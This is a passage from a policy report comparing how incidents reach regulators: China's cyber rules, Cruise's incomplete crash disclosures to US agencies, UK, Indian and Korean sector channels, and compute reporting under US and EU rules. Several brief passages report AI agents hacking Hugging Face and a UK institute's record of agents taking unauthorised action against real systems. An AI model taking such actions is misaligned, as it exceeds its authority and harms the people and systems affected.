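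The leniency is discretionary, though, so a company can't count on it. Huld warns that a report may lead to an investigation of other possible breaches, citing a recent case involving Dior. A company with several weaknesses to hide might prefer to risk the penalty for not reporting.

Agencies that fail to follow the reporting rules, and the people responsible within them, are also accountable under Chinese law and the national system of cybersecurity accountability. In the forwarding condition, the penalty $F$ therefore falls on the official who decides whether to send the report, while the EU's fines fell on whole countries. The measures do not set an amount, so it is hard to judge how much an official stands to lose.

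The national CAC also has more power over a province than Washington has over California. China is a unitary state with no rule against commandeering, so Beijing can order a provincial office to open its files. But the same hierarchy can make officials more reluctant to report, because the people who receive bad news may influence the sender's career, and a major incident can suggest that the province was badly run. In 2019, China's infectious disease law already punished officials for concealing outbreaks, but it did not get Wuhan's first cases into the reporting system.

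### Would an AI incident count?

The measures define an incident as an event that damages networks, information systems or the data and applications in them, and that harms the country, society or the economy as a result. The cause can be an attack, a software defect, human action or almost anything else. The measures would therefore apply if an AI agent broke into a company's systems and deleted its records, whether or not anyone had told the agent to, as long as the damage was large enough.

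Theft of model weights could also be covered even if nobody was hurt, unlike under the three US state laws. The developer would have to tell the province within four hours if the weights counted as "important data" whose theft threatened national security, or if the direct loss exceeded 5 million yuan. A frontier model costs far more than that to train, but the developer could argue that it had lost nothing directly because the thief only copied the weights.

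Under the Chinese rules, Hugging Face would have had to report the hack if its losses or the stolen data met one of the thresholds. The developer whose agents carried out the attack would have had to report it only if the incident had also done enough damage to the developer's own network. A report would therefore most likely have come from Hugging Face, which knew less about the cause than the developer did.

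Many AI failures do no damage to a network or its data. The software can be running normally when a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself or a hiring system rejects women. Such failures might break other Chinese laws, but they do not fit easily into a cybersecurity report. The EU's definition of a serious incident is much wider in this respect.

Even when an AI incident qualifies, the national office may have trouble recognising it. The official form, which JETRO reproduces, lists categories such as malicious software, cyberattack, data security and equipment failure, but none for AI. It also does not specifically ask for the model's name, so an analyst looking for failures of one model would have to search the free text for it. Adding an AI category and a field for the model's name would be a small change.

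The amended Cybersecurity Law mentions AI for the first time. Its Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. JETRO reads this as a statement of principle that places no direct duty on most companies. The article could give regulators a basis for a later rule on AI incidents.

It is uncertain how well companies and provinces keep to the new deadlines, and companies' record on an older duty is not encouraging. The Cybersecurity Law has required companies to grade and protect their systems since 2017, but JETRO finds that many, including Japanese firms in China, still have not put the scheme into practice. JETRO also expects few Japanese companies to have incidents large enough to report, so a small number of reports would not by itself show that companies were hiding incidents.

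The pollution study could measure dishonesty because it could compare the old readings with automatic ones. China's incident rules partly provide for a similar check. Companies must require their outside security and maintenance firms, by contract, to tell them promptly about any incident the firms detect. If the firms also had to send the national office a short notice with the date and the client's name, the office could compare those notices with the reports from the provinces.

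## Driverless cars: one crash reported to state and federal regulators

When a company reports the same event to several regulators, they can compare its accounts. Companies that run driverless cars in California report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, and to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues their permits. Robotaxi companies also answer to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. In October 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), left the worst part of a crash out of its first accounts to all three agencies.

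### The crash and the briefings

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, braked hard and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car's software wrongly labelled the impact as a side collision and did not detect that she was underneath, so the car began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour.

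An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel gives the fullest account of what happened next. Cruise (2024) commissioned it with GM and filed it with the CPUC. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. In a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, a company lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". But the staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and to discuss it only if officials asked.

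| | What happened on 3 October | When it had the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video kept cutting out, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | The same afternoon |
| DMV and Highway Patrol | The DMV says the video ended at the car's first stop, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | 13 October |
| CPUC | Cruise telephoned an analyst and did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly, officials asked about the movement, and Cruise confirmed it | Watched it on 3 October |

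Cruise's staff and the regulators disagree about some of this. Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV briefing said they had played the full video, though the connection was poor, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The Cruise employee who called the CPUC says he offered to show its analyst the video, but she recalls no such offer.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA are harder to excuse. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash. The first report, filed on 3 October, was written by a paralegal who did not know about the dragging, and it left the dragging out. The second, filed a week later, also left it out and stated that there were no updates. Nobody senior checked that report. Cruise added the dragging only in its third report, on 3 November, after GM had urged it to.

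### How the state found out

In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that it had learned of the car's second movement only "via discussion with another government agency", which it did not name. NHTSA and the three San Francisco departments had all seen or received the full video by the evening of 3 October, so any of them could have told the DMV. On 6 October, *Forbes* also published a local politician's claim about the dragging, so the DMV might have found out from the press even if no other agency had told it.

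The DMV asked Cruise for the full video on 10 October. Three days later, Cruise first showed the agency a nine-minute version that left out the clearest camera angles of the dragging. Officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day. At a tense meeting on 16 October, a Highway Patrol official told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such facts.

Cruise withheld information, and the comparison between agencies helped expose this. It is less certain whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent and blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, but it did not interview any of the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Some evidence in the report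 also suggests intent, as employees recalled hearing that a colleague who had attended the DMV briefing was relieved that officials hadn't noticed the dragging.

### The penalties

On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. The department's reasons were that the car's behaviour suggested the fleet was unsafe around pedestrians and that Cruise's silence had made this harder to judge. In its order on the commercial permit, the department cited a rule against misrepresenting safety information.

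Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Cruise. The CPUC approved a $112,500 settlement with the company that June, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September. In November, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

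Together these come to about $2.1 million, which is small for a company backed by GM. The suspension did much more damage because it stopped Cruise's driverless cars in its home city, and large layoffs followed. The heavier penalty therefore came from the state regulator, which Cruise had kept uninformed for longer than NHTSA. California has no similar power over AI developers, who do not need a state permit to train or release a frontier model.

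NHTSA learned more once it made its own inquiries. It says it discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested. Cruise later amended four other crash reports. Statistics Austria never followed up Salzburg's missing bonds in this way. On 16 October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into four incidents involving Cruise cars and pedestrians, two of which it knew about only from social media.

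### What each government collects

NHTSA collects crash reports under a Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, which binds named manufacturers and operators. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and covers crashes on public roads in which an automated system was switched on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. It applies to driverless systems and to driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

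A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For driverless systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. The company must report less serious driverless crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that figure, it must include a crash in the monthly report only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. If the company learns something materially new about a crash covered by the five-day deadline, it must update its report by the middle of the following month.

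Cruise had one day to file its first report under the earlier version of the order. A five-day deadline is slower, but it would have given the paralegal time to find out about the dragging. The maximum fine is now $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series. At that rate, the fine for one omission left uncorrected from 3 October to 3 November would be up to about $864,000.

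The order runs until April 2028. In a May 2026 notice, NHTSA asked the White House budget office, which must approve federal forms, to let it collect the reports for three more years.

California has traditionally relied on two kinds of report from companies testing driverless cars. Collision reports described individual crashes, including minor ones, and annual disengagement reports counted the times the system switched off or a human took over. On 28 April 2026, the state approved broader rules. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* says they expand reporting on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis did not change.

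A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine without hitting anything would therefore concern California regulators but would not appear in NHTSA's crash reports. The mileage figures are also useful because they allow crash rates to be compared. Ten crashes in 100,000 miles is 100 times the rate of ten crashes in 10 million miles.

### A crash in one count and not the other

The Cruise crash, the most serious in the company's history, appears in the federal count but not in California's collision reports for 2023. Cruise understood the state's form for describing a driverless car's crash to apply only to cars running under a testing permit, and this car was running under the permit for commercial service. Cruise sent NHTSA its three reports but sent the DMV only a standard accident form with insurance details and no description of the crash. The 2026 rules expand collision reporting and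 may have closed this gap.

A crash can also be reportable to the state but not to NHTSA. Suppose another driver bumps a driverless test car waiting at a red light and causes $600 of damage. Nobody is hurt and both cars drive away. Under the 2025 order, the company does not have to tell NHTSA. Before the 2026 revision, California's collision rule for test cars had no minimum damage, so the state would have counted this crash.

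Even a single regulator can have trouble counting crashes. NHTSA warns on its data page that two companies may report the same crash, and that it counts the crash twice if it can't match the reports. The order encourages but does not require a company to cite the number of another company's report on the same crash. NHTSA adds on a later version of the page that some companies had reported driver assistance as full automation and others had done the reverse.

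### Is the second report worth the trouble?

A second regulator helps most if the regulators share what they find. Suppose the DMV and two other agencies each have an independent 40% chance of spotting an omission. If they share nothing, the DMV's chance of learning about it stays at 40%. If each of the other agencies passes on half of what it spots, the DMV's chance rises to about 62%, and if they pass on everything, to 78%.

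These figures are optimistic because they treat the agencies' chances as independent. On 3 October, the same Cruise employee played the video, or tried to, at every video briefing, and his colleagues followed the same plan of waiting for questions. The San Francisco departments learned more, mainly because the connection happened to work that afternoon. Police and firefighters had also been at the scene. If a company gave every regulator the same incomplete account and there were no outside witnesses, the regulators would have nothing to compare it with.

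This makes it harder to reduce the work of double reporting. A single form sent to every regulator would save effort and make the counts match, but regulators could no longer check a company's account by comparing what it told each of them. They would have to check the form against other evidence, as NHTSA did with the video. A shared form still seems better for basic facts such as the time, place and model involved, with each regulator free to ask its own questions afterwards.

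Having to report the same crash more than once can also make the reports worse. Cruise briefed four sets of officials by video on 3 October, with a different team at almost every meeting. Some employees learned of the dragging only when they watched the video alongside the officials. One of Cruise's lawyers argued in a draft explanation that the first written report to NHTSA could leave out the dragging, partly because the company had already shown NHTSA the video. If a company can treat one disclosure to an agency as a substitute for another, it could easily treat a disclosure to one agency as a substitute for a disclosure to a second.

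Regulators can make the same mistake by assuming that another agency is handling the matter. There is no evidence that this assumption kept any agency from acting after the Cruise crash. But NHTSA had the full video on the first afternoon, and the DMV got it ten days later. The current federal order places duties on companies but does not require NHTSA to alert a state. Sending the state a short automatic message whenever a serious report arrives would take little effort, and the state could then ask the company for its own account.

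Some duplicate reports become unnecessary. Commercial drivers used to have to report their traffic violations to their home state. Inside Global Tech (2026) explains that the federal truck-safety regulator dropped this requirement in June 2026 because state licensing agencies have had to exchange such records electronically since 2024. No such system exists for crash reports, and much of what regulators want to know is on the company's own computers.

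State reporting also protects against the loss of federal reporting. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* mentions speculation early in the second Trump administration that NHTSA's order would be repealed. The agency eased the order instead. If it had repealed the order, California would still have had its own reports, but most other states would have had much less information.

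### Federal bills and state crash reports

It is unclear whether the vehicle bills pending in Congress would end state crash reporting. Existing law bars states from setting their own standards for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers. Crash reporting requirements are not performance standards, so they can exist alongside federal rules.

The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed in 2017 but the Senate did not, suggests how Congress might divide authority over driverless cars between federal and state regulators. It would have stopped states from regulating the cars' design, construction or performance, but left them their powers over licensing, insurance and crash investigations. A similar law would probably leave California's collision reports alone, though companies might argue that requiring reports on hard braking and system failures regulates performance.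 A clause that named incident reporting, as the FRONTIER Act does for AI models, would threaten California's reporting rules much more clearly.

Congress could also weaken state reporting rules without mentioning them, by taking away states' power to issue permits. California could still ask for reports, but it could no longer suspend a company's permits, the penalty that hurt Cruise most.

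## Sector regulators in the United Kingdom, India and South Korea

Road-safety regulators learn about driverless car crashes because the rules require companies to report them. The United Kingdom, India and South Korea have no general rule requiring companies to report AI failures. Regulators there usually learn of an AI failure only if it also falls into a category they already collect reports on, such as data breaches, network outages or faulty medical devices.

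### Reporting rules in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper from August 2026, is the most detailed comparison of these rules. It covers laws, official guidance, strategies and bills from 19 countries and the EU, excluding the United States and China. The paper divides 101 documents into separate provisions and records who must act, when, and what happens if they don't. It also records where a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

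The search found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, including some that only recommend reporting and some in bills that haven't passed. The paper argues that nobody can enforce a reporting duty without a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence. Three carry EU fines, two in Brazil allow a corrective order, and one in India removes an online platform's legal protection. The other two, both Indian, deliberately separate reporting from punishment. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions has a binding rule in force that makes the providers of AI models or systems report serious incidents.

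The study covers what documents require, so it can't show whether companies comply. It counted only duties that arise after serious harm, so it could have missed some rules on near misses. It also excludes defence and national security, where agencies may exchange reports under unpublished rules.

Eight of the provisions use a channel that a regulator had already set up for cyber incidents, financial crime, privacy and health-data breaches, or online safety. This helps because companies know where to send the report and the regulator already has power over them. Some financial rules also require firms to look for a common cause behind separate incidents, which no AI provision in the study does.

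The study finds that existing reporting systems tend to keep their original criteria when they are used for AI incidents. If an AI failure causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction, the company may not have to report it, however serious the harm. Regulators can change this without building a new system. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, tells the businesses it supervises to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes makes them suspicious. The authority can then pick out the AI cases.

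### A dangerous diet chatbot

Suppose a British company sells a weight-loss app with a chatbot that runs on an American developer's model. After the developer updates the model, the chatbot encourages some users to fast for dangerously long periods, and four of them end up in hospital. The app never stops working and leaks no data. The company doesn't sell the app to diagnose or treat an illness, so it is probably not a medical device.

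| UK regulator | What it must hear about | Why this failure probably doesn't count | What would make it count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Serious incidents with medical devices | The app has no stated medical purpose | The company sells it as a treatment for obesity |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Breaches of personal data that put people at risk | Nobody lost or exposed any data | Users' conversations leak |
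| Ofcom, for telecoms | Serious security failures and outages on phone and broadband networks | The networks kept working | The same model helps run a phone network and brings it down |
| Financial Conduct Authority | Anything it would reasonably expect a firm it supervises to disclose | The company is not a financial firm | A bank's chatbot gives customers ruinous advice about debt |

The financial rule is the broadest of the four because it bases reporting on what the regulator would want to know rather than on a list of faults. A bank could still misjudge what the regulator expects, but it couldn't decline to report an incident merely because its computers had kept running.

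Suppose the same update also affects a bank's debt adviser and an app that qualifies as a medical device. The financial and medical regulators would each receive one report, and neither would learn about the diet app. The developer would be best placed to connect the three failures, but no British rule requires it to report them. In the EU, it might have to report the injuries directly to the AI Office.

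### Who pools the reports in Britain?

At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that involve AI, and none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. No body appears to have a duty to pool what these regulators learn. The government relies partly on informal contact. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the AI Security Institute "co-ordinates and often speaks to" Ofcom. Such conversations can spread news of a striking incident but are unlikely to reveal a pattern in dozens of minor ones.

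The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is the closest thing Britain has to a central authority on them. Narayan (2026), in the April written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, described its role as building evidence about risks and informing government decisions. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It has no statutory mandate, so it can't require companies to hand over models, report incidents or change models that fail a test. In a published template, the institute asks companies to have procedures for reporting incidents, but not to report any.

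The institute does discover some incidents itself. In July 2026, it published an account of 19 events, spread across ten of its test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. It did not need companies to report these events, though it still relies on them to supply models.

That supply looked uncertain in September, after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which the institute said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all.

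Britain, like some other countries, watches for risks without requiring incident reports. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, 16 had relatively stable arrangements for spotting signs of risk, but few had them for reporting incidents.

### From a proposed database to a cyber bill

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in June 2024 that the government had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. It proposed that the government record incidents in its own use of AI, ask regulators to identify gaps in reporting, and build towards a pilot database. No central database seems to have followed.

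After the Hugging Face hack, the ICO said it was "monitoring developments closely" (ITPro, *Reports*). On 4 September 2026, a parliamentary committee wrote to Narayan to ask what the hack meant for Britain's AI safety framework (UK Parliament, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, the government published an AI policy update that listed no bill on frontier AI. The government also declined to support a proposed ban on superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

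On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. The government made no commitments by the deadline for its response, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

A single regulator could use one definition of an incident and would have clear responsibility for failures like the diet chatbot's, but it would have to duplicate some of the medical and financial expertise that existing regulators have. Those regulators told the committee in February that new legal powers would not be enough without closer cooperation and more money. A cheaper option would be to leave them in charge of their sectors and send a copy of every AI incident report to one office, which would also take reports that fit no sector.

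The government's own plan is narrower. On 12 October, Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The bill could suit such a rule because, as introduced in 2025, it would require essential services and some technology suppliers to report serious cyber incidents to both their own regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. If AI incidents were reported the same way, one national body would have a copy of each report.

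Critics doubt that the amendments will achieve much. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, points out that the government is still only considering incident reporting, and that the duty might fall on operators of essential services that suffer an incident, not on AI companies. A hospital attacked by a developer's agents would then have to report it, but the developer, which would know far more about the cause, might not have to. The rules would probably not cover the diet chatbot either, since it is neither an essential service nor the victim of a cyberattack.

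### India's proposed database

India has five provisions on reporting AI incidents, tied with the EU for the most in the twenty-jurisdiction study. None of India's provisions applies to the company that provides the AI model.

Two of the provisions come from CERT-In, the national agency for cyber incidents, which requires organisations to report within six hours. CERT-In has added attacks that use AI to the incidents that must be reported. If a criminal used an AI agent to break into a hospital's records, the hospital would have to tell CERT-In within six hours. The rule probably wouldn't apply if the hospital's own AI system recommended the wrong dose of a drug, because there would have been no attack. Agarwal and Nene (2026), cited in the study, describe a similar problem in Indian telecoms, where companies have many incident-reporting rules but none that refers to the failure of a general-purpose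 model.

India's AI Governance Guidelines of 2025 propose a national database of AI incidents that would fill some of this gap. Reporting to it would carry no threat of penalty. In the same year, a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, recommended "a tolerant, good-faith approach to encourage timely disclosure" by financial firms, with reporting deadlines that depend on how serious the incident is. The database and the committee's recommendations were still proposals when the study's search ended in July 2026. If India adopts both, it will need a rule for sharing reports between the central bank and the national database. Otherwise, the central bank could hold the reports of banking incidents while the database holds all the others.

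### South Korea's early warnings from banks

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places binding safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models. But neither the Act nor its implementing decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. Under financial-sector guidelines, however, financial companies should immediately report to their supervisor any actual or possible AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system.

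A Korean bank that notices its lending model behaving strangely can therefore report it before anyone loses money, if it fears that the same fault could spread to other banks. Such an early report is much more useful than one made only after harm is proven. The EU's code of practice also covers near misses, but only if the developer decides that the event seriously undermines its case for the model's safety. The Korean guidelines require only concern that an incident may happen, though the incident must be one that could spread through the financial system, so a fault that harms only a few hundred customers might not qualify.

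The guidelines are voluntary and set no consequence for firms that don't report. They may be harder to ignore in practice because, according to the study, a financial supervisor already oversees the firms it writes to, and a bank that disregards its advice can expect questions at their next meeting.

A bigger limitation is that the guidelines cover only financial companies. If the same model also gave bad advice in hospitals, neither the hospitals nor the developer would be expected to report anything under the guidelines. The science ministry, which administers the Basic Act, would have to learn about the bank's warning from the financial supervisor. In summer 2026, the government was consulting on a draft notice under the Act for operators of the most powerful models. Under that notice, the ministry might receive some reports directly.

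### Does removing the penalty help?

India is the only jurisdiction in the study that has deliberately left out penalties. Its reasoning is plausible, since a company is more likely to admit a mistake if the admission can't lead to a fine. There is no direct evidence from AI yet, because no study seems to have compared similar companies with and without penalties.

Voluntary reporting can produce many records. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. But it relies heavily on events that are already public, which are the ones a central authority least needs companies to disclose. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that there has been little work on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report voluntarily. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests using voluntary databases to check what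 companies report and to cover neglected fields such as AI in farming and legal aid.

Compulsion alone has also worked poorly, as the US law on deaths in custody showed. But that law's penalties were not enforced, so its failure is better evidence that penalties need enforcement than that compulsory reporting in general doesn't work.

Aviation offers some evidence for combining the two approaches. In 2001, Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers but protected them from punishment for most mistakes they reported. Reports then rose sharply, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of aviation safety specialists. Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so it is unclear which mattered more. An AI company also has different worries from an air traffic controller, as it may fear losing customers even if it faces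 no fine.

The forwarding condition from earlier can show why the combination might work for companies. It helps to divide the cost of reporting, $C$, into punishment for the incident, $P$, and lost business or embarrassment, $L$. A company reports when

$$B + qF > P + L$$

Suppose the help a company gets in return for reporting, $B$, is worth 1, while $P$ is 3 and $L$ is 2. Where reporting is voluntary, the penalty for silence, $F$, is zero. Promising not to punish the incident reduces what the company loses by reporting from 5 to 2, but that is still more than the benefit, so the company stays silent. If reporting is compulsory and $F$ is 10, the company reports when $q$, the chance of getting caught, is above 40%. If the government also promises not to punish the incident, that threshold falls to 10%.

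On these invented numbers, a purely voluntary system would collect only incidents that barely embarrass the company. India could keep its promise not to punish companies for what they report and still fine those that hide serious incidents. The promise shouldn't protect a company that caused harm deliberately, stop injured people from suing, or prevent a regulator from ordering repairs. Otherwise a company could file a report mainly to escape responsibility.

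## Who receives data on computing power

Incident reports reach a central authority only after something has gone wrong, but data on computing power could show it beforehand which companies are training the largest models and where they could train more. Developers know how much computing power their training runs used, and both the United States and the European Union have tried to make them report it directly to central authorities. Information about data centres is scattered among operators, utilities, grid managers, towns and states, so there are many more points at which it might not be passed on.

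### The American rule that never took effect

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful general-purpose models, and from anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster. The department sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified on 26 January 2024. That September, it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require regular reports.

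The proposed rule covered any training run of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the state laws later adopted. A separate survey would cover models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. The rule also covered clusters that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had internal networks faster than 300 gigabits per second. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes roughly 100,000 chips if each performs about 10^15.

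Companies would have emailed the department every quarter about activities above the thresholds, including any planned for the six months after the notice was due. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would still have to confirm this for seven quarters, so the department would notice if it simply stopped reporting. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

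No state office had a role in this, and the department declared that the rule had no implications for federalism. The rule avoided the commandeering problem because it placed duties only on companies and individuals.

The order required cluster owners to disclose each cluster's location and total computing power, but the draft rule's list of topics for the department's questions included neither. The list covered training plans, security, ownership of model weights and safety tests. It was a minimum, so the department could have added questions about location and computing power.

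The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for its legal authority. The Act lets the president demand information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The department argued that military equipment increasingly depends on AI, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models and how reliable they were. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, replied that parts of the order overreached, because earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises. The Act expressly allows industry studies, so a survey of large computing clusters is fairly easy to defend. A court might have been more sceptical of an indefinite duty to hand over safety test results, which looks more like general regulation of AI.

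President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so no court had to decide the question. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as unfinished two months before the rescission, and no final version seems to have followed. The department presumably still has the answers to its 2024 survey, but they are now nearly three years old.

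A president could order a new survey under the same Act, as long as the Act is in force. Four of the Act's sections never expire, but the section on collecting information can, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). An update by the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave the expiry date as 30 September 2026. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that a stopgap law signed that September extended authorities for defence production, among many others. The law's funding runs only until 11 December.

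Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Taking part is voluntary, and the order selects models by their hacking ability, not by computing power.

Under direct reporting, a lower tier of government cannot choose whether to pass data on, but in this case it also meant that nobody else had the data. If a state had collected the same figures under its own law, repealing the federal order would not have ended that collection.

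### Two weeks to tell the Commission

The EU put its reporting duty in legislation. Article 51 of the AI Act sets the threshold for presumed systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The second condition matters because developers reserve computing power long before they use it, as the Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, points out.

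The notification must include the estimated number of operations and the method used to estimate it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission therefore gets the figure directly, without going through a national authority.

Suppose a developer decides on 16 April 2027 to start a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations in June. The AI Act would require it to tell the Commission by 30 April. Under the American proposal, the developer would have just missed a quarterly deadline and could wait until 15 July to report the run, which would already be under way.

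| | Proposed US rule | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Threshold for a model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Threshold for a cluster | 10^20 operations per second, with a fast network | None |
| When the company reports | Every quarter, with plans for the next six months | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that it will |
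| Number of operations | Not on the list of required topics | Required, with the method |
| Position in December 2026 | Apparently never final, and its order repealed | In force |

A developer can argue in its notification that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it must publish a list of the models classified as posing systemic risk. But it first has to learn that an unnotified model exists, and the Act has no separate reporting rule for computing clusters that could help it find one.

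### Estimating a training run

Developers and outsiders often estimate the computing used to train a language model with a rule of thumb, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues popularised in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a total, which is two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

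A model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs about

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

operations. This is 20% above the American threshold and 12 times the European one. The formula also reproduces an example from the Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes out at 7.5 × 10^22.

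The result depends heavily on which parameters are counted, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the larger model used a tenth of them, the run would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the European threshold but far below the American one. An outsider who knew only the model's advertised size would overestimate the number of operations by a factor of ten.

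The formula also leaves out much of the computing done after the first round of training. Developers now generate large amounts of text with their own models and train on the best of it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the developer in the example generated 3 × 10^13 tokens with a model of the same size, that would add 6 × 10^25 operations, increasing the total by half.

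An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines lists what developers have to include. They must count all the computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, including what they use to generate private synthetic data that they later discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Safety tests, failed experiments and the computing that went into a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer distils into a smaller one don't count. The last exclusion could keep a fairly capable small model under the threshold, although the parent would need its own notification if it met the conditions.

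The other common method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they actually worked. In another of the Commission's examples, a model with only one billion parameters used 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, or 6.5 × 10^23 operations. This is almost nine times as much as the 3.8-billion-parameter model needed. Each chip averaged about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly half its theoretical maximum, so an estimate that assumed full speed would be about twice the true figure.

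Developers may use either method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For a reported 1.2 × 10^26, the true figure could be from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26. The European threshold is so far below this range that the error makes no difference. With a threshold of 10^26, whether the model counted would depend on the error, and a developer close to the threshold could choose favourable assumptions.

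Outsiders have even less information, since they seldom know how many tokens a developer used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* had to rely on third-party estimates to conclude that France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere had not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

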